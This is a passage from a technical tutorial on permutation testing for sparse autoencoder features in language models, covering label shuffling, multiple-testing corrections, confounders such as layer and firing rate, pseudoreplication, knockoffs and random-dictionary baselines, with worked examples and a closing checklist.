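$$\frac{\lfloor P\alpha \rfloor + 1}{P+1}$$

where $\lfloor P\alpha \rfloor$ is $P\alpha$ rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a 5% level, this is $2/21$, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, which hardly matters for one test.

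Suppose a researcher computes each p-value as the fraction of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. If they test 16,384 features separately, with 1,000 shuffles each, they should expect about 16 p-values of exactly zero even if no feature has the property. These false positives survive any correction for multiple testing, because multiplying zero by 16,384 still gives zero. Adding one to both the number of shuffles that score at least as high and the total number of shuffles makes the smallest possible p-value $1/1{,}001$, so no feature would survive such a correction by luck.

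Phipson and Smyth justify the formula by comparing the permutation test with a Monte Carlo test, which simulates new data sets from the null hypothesis. Hemerik and Goeman consider this proof incomplete because shuffles all reuse the same measurements, so a shuffled statistic isn't an independent draw from the null distribution, as a simulated one would be. Their own proof uses the group conditions. If the permitted shuffles form a group, the $P+1$ labellings are statistically the same whichever one is treated as the starting point, so the ranking argument holds. Without those conditions, adding one to the numerator and denominator doesn't make the test valid, as the balanced shuffles show.

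The formula gives a slightly larger p-value than the exact one when the sampled shuffles can repeat. For two groups of five and 100 random shuffles, none of which reaches the observed value, it gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. The difference disappears when the number of possible labellings is much larger than $P$. For small groups, the `permp` function in the R package `statmod` computes the exact value.

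The test is valid but weak when $P$, the number of shuffles, is small. With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and it occurs only if no shuffle gives a statistic as extreme as the observed one. A few thousand shuffles take so little computing time that there's rarely a reason to use fewer.

### Testing many features or tokens at once

One way to limit false positives across a dictionary is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 16,384 features and a 5% level, this gives a cut-off of about 0.000003. With $P$ shuffles, a p-value can't go below $1/(P+1)$, so reaching that cut-off takes at least 327,679 shuffles. Reaching it also takes at least 11 samples in each of two equal groups, because smaller groups don't have enough distinct labellings.

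The maximum statistic avoids both problems. Let $t_j$ be the observed statistic for feature $j$, and $t_j(g)$ its value after shuffle $g$. Apply each shuffle to all features at once and keep only the largest value:

$$M(g) = \max_j\, t_j(g)$$

Each feature is then compared with these maxima instead of with its own shuffled values:

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with } M(g) \ge t_j\}}{P+1}$$

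If the labels carry no information about any feature, a false positive occurs only when the largest observed statistic is unusually high compared with the shuffled maxima. That comparison is one permutation test of one statistic, so its false-positive rate at the 5% level is at most 5%, regardless of how many features the dictionary has.

If the labels carry information about some features, keeping those features in the calculation can only raise the maxima. This makes the test stricter for the remaining features, so the chance of any false positive among them is still at most 5%. This argument is valid only if the samples are exchangeable for all the remaining features jointly, not just for each one separately.

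The same method works for tokens. Suppose the researcher in the eight-feature example had measured two tokens, and the second token's shifts were the same eight numbers, possibly in a different order across the features. For each token, two of the 70 labellings give a difference of at least 1.10. If these are four different labellings, the maximum reaches 1.10 in 4 of 70, and the first token's adjusted p-value is 0.057. If the two tokens respond identically, the same two labellings count for both, and the adjusted p-value stays at 0.029. Bonferroni would double the p-value in either case. The maximum statistic corrects less when the tests are correlated, because each shuffle preserves the correlations. Logit shifts are highly correlated across tokens, since features tend to move groups of related tokens together.

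Features or tokens with large, noisy shifts will produce most of the maxima and hide smaller but more consistent effects. The usual remedy is to divide each feature's difference by its standard error and recompute both in every shuffle.

### Shuffling feature categories

Researchers can shuffle three kinds of label, and shuffling each kind tests a different claim. In the eight-feature example, the labels are feature categories, and the claim is that features in one category have different effects from features in another.

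The statistic can use either a single logit or whole logit-shift profiles. For instance, a researcher could take the average cosine similarity between the profiles of features in the same category and subtract the average for features in different categories. A large positive value would mean that the categories group features with similar effects.

The test should shuffle the labels of features, not the labels of pairs. Eight features in two categories of four form 28 pairs, 12 within a category and 16 between categories. Shuffling the pair labels freely would allow over 30 million arrangements, nearly all of them impossible, because if features 1 and 2 share a category and so do 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 must as well. Shuffling the feature labels gives at most 70 labellings, and at most 35 distinct values of this statistic because swapping the category names doesn't change it. The smallest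 valid p-value is therefore $1/35 \approx 0.029$, whereas shuffling pair labels could give a p-value near one in 30 million from the same data.

Phipson and Smyth recommend shuffling samples instead of genes when there's a choice, because the test requires the shuffled items to be independent and genes usually aren't. Features from one dictionary usually aren't independent either. Suppose the eight features are four pairs of near-duplicates, with two pairs in each category. There are only six ways to divide four independent items evenly between two categories, so the p-value shouldn't be below $1/6$. Shuffling all eight labels separately could still give $1/70$.

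### Shuffling matches between dictionaries

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random seeds learn different features. Researchers often match these features one to one by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The claim to test is that a feature's effect is more similar to the effect of its match than to the effect of another feature from the second autoencoder.

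This is easy with stored shifts. We compute the similarity between every feature in the first dictionary and every feature in the second, average it over the true matches, then shuffle the matches and average again. With $n$ pairs there are $n!$ arrangements, so four pairs can give a p-value as low as $1/24 \approx 0.042$.

The nearest published example uses ablation in vision models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a vector for each patch. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the two changes in the network's output. Write $\delta$ for the first change and $\delta'$ for the second. The pair passes if

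$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of images. This is a demanding criterion. Even if the second change has the best possible size, its cosine with the first has to be at least 0.87.

Li then shuffled the matches among 128 sampled features in each of three settings and scored them on 500 new images:

| Setting | True matches that pass | Shuffled matches that pass |
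|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 54 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 230 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 356 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 |

In total, none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. The matching clearly carries information about the effects, but these counts don't give a permutation p-value. The 1,536 shuffled pairs in each setting come from only three shuffles, and three shuffles can't give a p-value below $1/4$, however many pairs each one contains.

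The shuffles also never left a feature with its own match. Such shuffles don't form a group, because they exclude the one that changes nothing, but this makes little practical difference here. Li shuffled separately for each of the 20 ordered pairs of dictionaries, and an unrestricted shuffle keeps one item in place on average, so about 20 of the 512 feature pairs would have kept their true match. At the observed pass rates, roughly 2, 9 and 14 of those would have passed in the three settings, far below the observed totals of 54, 230 and 356.

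A bigger limitation is that the hypothesis was easy to reject. Two unrelated features usually have very different directions, and two perpendicular effects of equal size give a ratio of 2, eight times the limit. In the main experiment, none of the 2,048 weak matches at DINOv2 layer 6 (pairs with a decoder or encoder cosine of 0.7 or lower) passed. Most shuffled pairs are presumably even weaker matches. A harder comparison would replace each match with the second-most similar feature. Li reports adding the shuffled control after seeing the main results.

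In another check, Li copied each dictionary, kept every decoder direction in place, and moved the encoder weights and biases to different features. Each feature and its copy then had the same decoder direction but were active on different parts of the images, and none of 640 pairs passed in any setting. If Li had injected the features at a fixed strength instead of ablating them, every pair would have passed with a ratio of zero, because injection adds only the decoder direction. The same shuffle can therefore give opposite results for ablation and injection, so researchers have to state in their conclusion which one they used.

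### Shuffling sample labels

The labels can also belong to texts. Researchers often look for features by comparing two sets of texts and keeping those that are more active in one set. With tens of thousands of features, some will differ between any two sets. Shuffling the text labels shows how large the biggest difference would be by chance.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this before their steering experiments. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 20 open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, and 20 practical requests, such as a soup recipe, 100 times each. They averaged each feature's activation over each answer. They then compared 1,633 open-ended answers that used words such as "consciousness" or "reality" with 1,994 practical answers that didn't. For each of about 32,000 features, they subtracted the practical group's average activation from the open-ended group's, and used the largest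 difference as the statistic.

The observed maximum was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles of the answers' labels, the maximum averaged 1.43, with 95% of the values apparently between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55. The p-value is $1/201$, just under 0.005, which matches the reported value.

Feature 29108 had the largest difference, 11.87, but they went on to steer a different feature most. Because they recorded the maximum from each of the 200 shuffles, the same shuffles can test feature 29108 too. If only about 2.5% of the maxima exceeded 3.34, at most about 5 of the 200 could have reached 11.87, so its adjusted p-value is no more than about 0.03.

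They ranked the features by a different score, which standardises each difference across the dictionary by subtracting the average over all features and dividing by the standard deviation over all features. That score misled when they used it for the shuffles, because it came out larger under random labels than under the real ones. A small example shows how this can happen. Take a dictionary of five features:

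| | Differences | Largest difference | Largest standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 30, 25, 20, 0, 0 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Random labels | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Standardising the feature differences across the dictionary removes their overall size, which the shuffles are supposed to test. The standard deviation is large under the real labels because several features differ strongly. Under random labels almost nothing differs, so the standard deviation is tiny and a trivial difference looks large after standardising. A permutation test with this statistic would still be valid, but it could easily miss a huge effect. Dividing each feature's difference by that feature's own standard error avoids this problem, because it doesn't involve the other features.

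The result is hardly surprising, because essays about consciousness and instructions for changing a tyre use different words, so some features will certainly be more active in one than in the other. The answers came from only 40 prompts, and answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so keeping all answers to a prompt together when shuffling the labels would have been a stricter test. With a gap of 31.55 to 1.43, the conclusion would probably still hold.

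More importantly for measuring a feature's function, this null tests activations, not logit shifts. The researchers used steering to show effects on the output.

None of the studies cited here shuffles labels on injected logit shifts, but the same design works if the labels describe contexts. Suppose a researcher injects every feature into 10 prompts of computer code and 10 of ordinary prose, and asks which features raise a given logit more in code. There are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 prompts into two groups of 10. Each shuffle relabels the prompts for all features at once, and the researcher builds the null distribution from the largest code-minus-prose difference across features in each shuffle. Near-duplicate features don't invalidate the test, because each shuffle keeps a prompt's shifts for all features together. The prompts must be independent, though, so ten excerpts from the same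 program would count as closer to one prompt than to ten.

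## How a permutation test goes wrong

A permutation test can give a small p-value even when the researcher's claim is false. This usually happens because shuffling the labels also breaks patterns in the data other than the link between label and effect. Researchers can also mistake a correct p-value for support for a stronger claim than the one they tested.

### Labels that track the layer

Suppose that the features in the eight-feature example come from two layers. The four with shifts 2.2, 1.9, 1.4 and 0.9 come from a late layer and the rest from an early one:

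| Layer | Shifts of X features | Shifts of Y features |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 2.2, 1.9, 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Early | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |

Every late-layer feature has a larger shift than every early-layer one, and most X features are in late layers. Layer is therefore a confounder, because X features could show larger shifts overall even if label and shift were unrelated within each layer. An unrestricted shuffle moves labels between layers, so it breaks the label's link to layer as well as its link to shift.

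The remedy is to shuffle labels only within each layer. Three of the four late features must get the label X, and so must one of the four early features, which leaves

$$\binom{4}{3} \times \binom{4}{1} = 16$$

labellings. The real one gives the largest difference of the 16, so the one-sided p-value is $1/16 \approx 0.063$, compared with 0.029 before. (The labelling that beat it in the unrestricted test put X on all four late features, which is no longer allowed.) *Hypothesis testing at the extremes* (2014) counts the permutations within strata as the product of the factorials of their sizes. Here that is $4! \times 4! = 576$, and each of the 16 labellings occurs 36 times among them.

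The average difference over the 16 labellings is 0.60, so the layers alone would produce more than half of the observed 1.10. The remaining 0.50 may still be a real effect of the label. But the smallest p-value this test can give is $1/16$, so no result could have passed the 5% cut-off. Twice as many features in the same proportions would allow 784 labellings, which would lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.001.

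In Cho and colleagues' ablations on Gemma-2-2B, effects were 13 to 30 times as large in the last quarter of layers as in the first. Their main test accounts for this difference by comparing features with controls from the same layer.

### Other confounders

Labels can also correlate with the length of the decoder vector. If a researcher multiplies raw decoder vectors by $\alpha$, the group with longer vectors gets stronger injections. Scaling every vector to length one removes this difference, but injecting each feature at its typical activation can bring it back.

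Firing rate, the share of tokens on which a feature is active, is another possible confounder. A feature is easier to describe when plenty of text activates it, so a set of confidently labelled features may contain too many that fire often.

The frequency of the affected token can matter too. Cho and colleagues sorted 26,594 features from six models by the kind of token they affect. Removing a feature lowered the token's logit by 0.52 on average for numbers, 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for content nouns. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by rank, gave a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-72}$. But function words are much more common than content nouns, with frequency ranks in Gemma of about 80 to 800, against 2,800 to 9,100 for content nouns. The test doesn't hold frequency, layer or model fixed, so any of these could account for part of the difference.

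A table of layer, decoder length, firing rate and token frequency for each group will show most of these problems. An imbalance can affect the result even if it isn't statistically significant, so a significance test is not a good way to dismiss it. In the eight-feature example, 17 of the 70 labellings put at least three X features in the late layer, so the imbalance could easily arise by chance, yet it produced over half of the difference.

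With several confounders, shuffling only within groups that match on all of them may allow very few labellings. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) describes transforming the measurements to make them at least approximately exchangeable before shuffling them. A common transformation is to predict each shift from the confounders by regression and keep the residual, the part that the regression doesn't explain. The paper computes the maximum statistic from the shuffled values, so one procedure handles both confounders and multiple tests.

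In the example, this means subtracting each layer's average shift, 1.6 or 0.4. The difference between X and Y falls to 0.50, and 3 of the 70 labellings give a difference at least that large, so $p \approx 0.043$. This is below 5%, but I wouldn't rely on it with so few features. The four residuals in each layer must sum to zero, and those in the late layer vary more than those in the early layer, so they aren't exactly exchangeable. *Correcting Confounding via Random Selection of Background Variables* (2022) bases exact control of false positives on exchangeability, so approximate exchangeability gives only approximate control.

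Restricted shuffles can also go wrong if the restriction is too loose. Suppose three features fire on 1%, 1.8% and 3% of tokens, and a researcher allows two features to swap labels if their rates differ by less than a factor of two. The first can swap with the second and the second with the third, so two swaps can carry a label from the first feature to the third, although those two can't swap directly. This means the permitted shuffles don't form a group. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) gives examples of restricted shuffles from genetics and ecology, and warns that such tests may be invalid. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting features into fixed bins by firing rate and shuffling only within bins.

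### Four hundred rows from eight features

Injecting eight features into 50 contexts gives 400 logit shifts, but there are still only eight labelled features. Shuffling the labels separately for each shift treats 50 measurements of one feature as if they came from 50 features, a mistake known as false replication or pseudoreplication.

Suppose the shifts in the eight-feature example are averages over 50 contexts, and that each feature's shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 across those contexts. If we shuffle the 400 rows, the difference in means has a standard deviation of about 0.077. The observed 1.10 is then 14 standard deviations from zero, and no realistic number of shuffles would produce a difference that large. The correct p-value, before allowing for layers, is still 0.029.

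We can also measure the row shuffle's false-positive rate by treating each of the 70 labellings of the features in turn as the real one. Of these, 30 pass the row-shuffle test at the one-sided 5% level, a false-positive rate of 43%.

A p-value far smaller than the number of labelled features allows is a sign that the test shuffled labels across individual rows instead of whole features. Averaging each feature's shifts before testing fixes this, as does moving all 50 of a feature's rows together when its label changes. Adding contexts makes each feature's average more precise, but increasing the number of possible labellings requires more features.

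*Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) describes how to shuffle labels when the same subjects are measured repeatedly (PERMANOVA tests whether groups differ across many measurements at once). If a label belongs to the subject, the shuffle reassigns it between whole subjects. If it belongs to the observation, such as which visit a patient is on, the shuffle stays within each subject. In an injection experiment the features are the subjects, so a feature's category is shuffled between features, and a context's type, such as code or prose, is shuffled within each feature. The paper's scheme shuffles each subject's observations separately, but injected features share the same contexts, so every feature should get the same shuffle of context labels. Otherwise one unusual prompt, which may shift hundreds of features at once, would count as hundreds of independent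 observations.

Confidence intervals also need to account for pairs that share a feature. Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each setting, but they came from only 640 sampled features with four matches each. Li therefore computed intervals by resampling features, keeping each feature's pairs together. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 11.9% of pairs passed, with an interval of 9.6% to 14.2%. Treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval of roughly 10.6% to 13.2%, a little over half as wide.

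### Testing a whole similarity matrix

The 28 pairs among the eight features aren't independent either, so a test that uses pairs has to shuffle the features rather than the pairs. This matters when a researcher asks whether features with similar descriptions also have similar effects. The researcher then has two matrices, $A$ and $B$, where $A_{ij}$ is the similarity of the logit-shift profiles of features $i$ and $j$, and $B_{ij}$ is the similarity of their descriptions.

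The standard tool is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967. As *Identification of genes associated with complex traits by testing the genetic dissimilarity* describes it, the statistic multiplies matching entries and adds them up:

$$Z(\pi) = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\, B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a shuffle of the features, and the observed value uses the original order. Each shuffle reorders the rows and columns of $B$ together, which reassigns the descriptions among the features. Eight features can be ordered in $8! = 40{,}320$ ways.

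The earlier test of feature categories is a special case, in which $B_{ij}$ is 1 when two features share a category and 0 otherwise.

*Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011), the main criticism of the Mantel test, argues that researchers shouldn't use it when both variables may be autocorrelated, meaning that nearby items tend to have similar values. Its examples come from biology, where neighboring populations tend to be alike. In a language model, the nearest equivalent of location is the layer.

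Suppose effects and descriptions both change gradually with depth, for unrelated reasons. Features from neighbouring layers will then be similar in both matrices, and features from distant layers will differ in both. Shuffling scatters the descriptions across layers, which destroys this pattern in one matrix and makes the shuffled values of $Z$ too small for a fair comparison. *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* explains the failure in the same way and notes that the resulting p-values are too low.

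A partial Mantel test adjusts for a third matrix, such as the distance between layers, but Guillot and Rousset found that it is almost as biased as the ordinary test. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* summarises four studies of the method with conflicting results. One found appropriate false-positive rates, for example, while another found false positives when traits spread between neighbouring cultures.

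The simplest solution is to use features from one layer, or to permute rows and columns only within layers. The chromosome study instead shuffles entries only among pairs that are a similar distance apart. For features, this would mean shuffling among pairs with the same gap between their layers. It preserves the trend with depth, but it brings back the problem with shuffling pairs, because it ignores that each feature belongs to many pairs.

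### Labels written from the output

Suppose a researcher labels features by their top tokens under direct logit attribution (DLA), then injects them and finds that "Arabic" features raise the logits of Arabic tokens. Shuffling the labels will give a tiny p-value, because the direct path to the logits almost guarantees that the labels match the effects. The test would pass even in a model with no later layers.

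New contexts don't help here, because DLA gives the same tokens in every context. One remedy is to take the labels from a different source, such as the text that activates the feature. Another is to subtract the direct effect and test what remains. In the toy model, DLA labels $f$ an A feature. Injecting it at $\alpha = 2$ from $h = (0, 0, 2)$ shifts the logits by $(1.2, 3.2)$. The direct effect is $(1.2, 0)$, which matches the label. The remainder, $(0, 3.2)$, comes from the neuron and is entirely on token B, so the label is wrong about it.

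Cho and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, because they chose features by their closeness to a token's embedding and then measured that token's logit. They compared these features with others that were similarly close to an embedding but didn't meet their definition of a single-token feature. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine combinations of layer and dictionary they checked. A control matched on the property used for selection is a good option when there's no independent source of labels.

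### Choosing and testing on the same data

A permutation test can also be circular if the features were chosen by their measured shifts. If none of a dictionary's 16,384 features responds differently to code and prose, the 100 that seem to favour code most will still average about 2.8 standard errors above zero because of noise alone. Testing those 100 on the same prompts would then seem to confirm that they favour code.

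One remedy is to split the prompts. With 10 code prompts and 10 prose prompts, a researcher could choose the features on five of each and test them on the other ten. Those ten can be labelled in 252 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.004.

The other remedy uses all 20 prompts but repeats the selection inside every shuffle:

```
def run(labels):
    chosen = select(shifts, labels)
    return stat(shifts[chosen], labels)

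t_obs = run(labels)
null = [run(shuffle(labels)) for i in range(P)]
```

Each shuffled run picks the 100 features that look best under its own labels, as the real run does, so it benefits from noise just as much. A common error is to choose the features once and shuffle the labels only for the final statistic, which leaves the shuffled runs without that advantage. Everything the researcher tuned belongs inside `select`, including the injection strength, the token and the layer. If someone made a choice by eye, code can't repeat it, so the result has to be tested on new contexts instead.

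Li's study shows that seemingly consistent results can disappear on new data. Li tested whether two features could agree at the layer being edited but differ in their effect on the output. In eight pairs, the two measures seemed to disagree in the same direction on every half of two earlier image sets. Li then scored these pairs on 250 images not used in any earlier step, and only one pair still showed the disagreement.

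### Controlling errors across many tests

The maximum statistic controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive. This is the right standard for a claim about one particular feature. It can be too strict for a researcher who wants a list of candidates to study further and can accept a few false positives.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

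$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and report the first $k$ results. Here $q$ is the acceptable rate. Take five p-values, 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, with $q = 0.05$. The fourth is below its limit of 0.04 and the fifth is above its limit of 0.05, so the procedure reports four results. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.01 and reports one.

Cho and colleagues applied this procedure once across all 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary, rather than separately for each model. With 178 significant results, the cut-off is about 0.043, compared with 0.00024 under Bonferroni. If the expected rate held in this sample, no more than about nine of the 178 would be false positives.

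The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so someone who picks the five most striking of 178 entries could end up with mostly false ones. The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which is hard to verify for a dictionary of features.

A permutation p-value can't go below $1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is the number of shuffles. With 16,384 features and 1,000 shuffles, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't find anything at the 5% level unless at least 328 features reach that minimum. If only 50 features are truly affected, it will miss all of them. Running more shuffles fixes this if there are enough distinct labellings.

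### Model-X knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without shuffling labels. For each feature, the researcher generates a fake with the same correlations with the other features but no extra information about the outcome. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its fake.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to sentiment in film reviews. The data were 4,096 sentences labelled positive or negative, and the features came from a dictionary of 32,768 for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The method worked as follows:

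1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation, because estimating all the correlations needs more sentences than features.
2. Generate 512 knockoffs from a normal distribution with matching covariances.
3. Fit a regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
4. For each feature, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
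5. Report the features with $W_j$ above a threshold.

If a feature carries no information of its own, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

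With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or lower.

The paper suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". This claim is too strong, because the false discovery rate is an average over repeated experiments, and the share of false positives in one list could be higher. The paper also concludes that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can carry signal and still miss the threshold. And it treats the features with the most negative values as misleading patterns, although under the method's own assumptions about half of all uninformative features should have negative values.

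A bigger concern is that the knockoffs are normally distributed, so they are rarely zero and often negative. Sparse features are often exactly zero and, in most dictionaries, never negative. The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs match the real features' joint distribution, and it isn't clear how much this mismatch matters.

Knockoffs also test a different claim from a permutation test. If two near-duplicate features both track sentiment, a permutation test that shuffles the sentence labels can detect both, but knockoffs may miss both because each feature adds little once the other is in the regression. Testing what each feature adds helps if the aim is a list without redundant features.

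Enkhbayar's test, like the label shuffle in the steering-grid study, relates activations to labels and does not measure effects on the output. Applying this construction to logit shifts would require more contexts than features, which is hard with a large dictionary.

### Small p-values for small effects

A p-value depends on the number of units as well as the size of the effect. If two groups each had 8,192 features, with a standard deviation of 1 logit in their shifts, a difference of 0.05 logits between the groups would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.0007. That difference changes a token's odds by only 5%.

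In the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found a significant effect in all 26 layers, but in the first quarter of layers the token's logit fell by only 0.02 on average, which lowers the token's odds by about 2%. A report should therefore give the difference in logits, with an interval, next to the p-value.

A small p-value doesn't show that the label is the right one. If a group labelled "emotion words" contains mostly adjectives, the label "adjectives" might pass the same test. To choose between the two labels, the researcher needs to test emotional nouns and neutral adjectives, or shuffle the emotion labels among adjectives only.

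### Shuffling the identities of features

The null hypothesis may also be too easy to reject. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tested whether it matters which feature each activation belongs to. They encoded the model's internal state as usual, then randomly reassigned each activation to a different feature's decoder direction, with one fixed reassignment per model, keeping the number and size of the active values the same. When they put the resulting reconstruction into GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, each model's loss moved much further from its original value than with the correct reconstruction.

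A single reassignment per model gives no null distribution, and by the formula from the previous section, it can't give a p-value below $1/2$. More reassignments would surely have confirmed the result, because a sum of the wrong directions is mostly unrelated to the original vector.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal caution that a learned dictionary with no interpretable features could be just as sensitive to the shuffle. Even a dictionary of random directions should be sensitive if its encoder has learned how much of each direction to use.

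### Random dictionaries as a baseline

To find out whether trained features are special, researchers need to compare them with features from a dictionary that couldn't have learned the same things. A random dictionary is a stricter control than random directions, because its encoder can still adapt to the directions it is given.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three restricted kinds of sparse autoencoder. In the first, the decoder directions are random and never change. In the second, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so each feature's activation pattern is largely determined before training.

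They compared these with ordinary dictionaries, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can predict which texts activate a feature, given the feature's description. Probing measures how accurately text can be classified from a single feature. Causal editing measures how well an intervention changes one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others.

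| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU dictionary) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Probing (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders.

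The near-ties on interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen dictionaries, which are not fully random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can move these vectors a long way toward a learned direction. With completely frozen directions, causal editing is clearly worse than in trained dictionaries, though better than one might expect. In probing, however, random directions did as well as trained ones.

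Li's study also includes a frozen-decoder control. None of the 3,200 pairs between a trained feature and its closest match in a random dictionary passed the output test in any setting. This was almost inevitable, because the closest of 6,144 random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature. The control rules out chance matches as the explanation for features that recur across seeds, but it doesn't test whether random features have useful effects of their own.

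For injected features, a fairer comparison would repeat the whole experiment with a random dictionary. The researcher would label its features by the same procedure, inject them at the same strengths in the same contexts, and compare the size of the group difference with the trained dictionary's. If both dictionaries give $p = 0.001$ and a difference of 0.5 logits, the labels are informative in both, and the test detects no benefit from training the directions.

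The labels in that comparison apply to whole dictionaries, so thousands of features from one trained and one random dictionary give only one unit per group. Korznikov and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with a single seed and repeated one sparsity level with three seeds. With three trained and three random dictionaries, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. With five of each, there are 252 ways, and the smallest p-value falls to about 0.004.

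### A checklist for a reported result

1. How many labelled units are there? Count features, prompts or dictionaries, whichever carry the labels, and not rows, pairs or tokens.
2. Is the p-value possible with that many units and shuffles? It should never be zero.
3. Do the groups differ in layer, decoder length, firing rate or token frequency? If so, look for shuffles within matched groups.
4. Where did the labels come from? If the source was the feature's output tokens, look for a test of the indirect effect or a matched control.
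5. Did anyone use the same shifts to choose the features, tokens, layer or injection strength? The test then needs new contexts, or a selection step inside every shuffle.
6. How many tests did the researchers run, including those they don't discuss, and does the correction cover all of them?
7. How large is the difference in logits, and how wide is its interval?
8. Would a weaker claim explain the result? Look for a rival label, the second-best match or a random dictionary.
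9. Does the conclusion keep to the intervention, strength and contexts that the experiment used?
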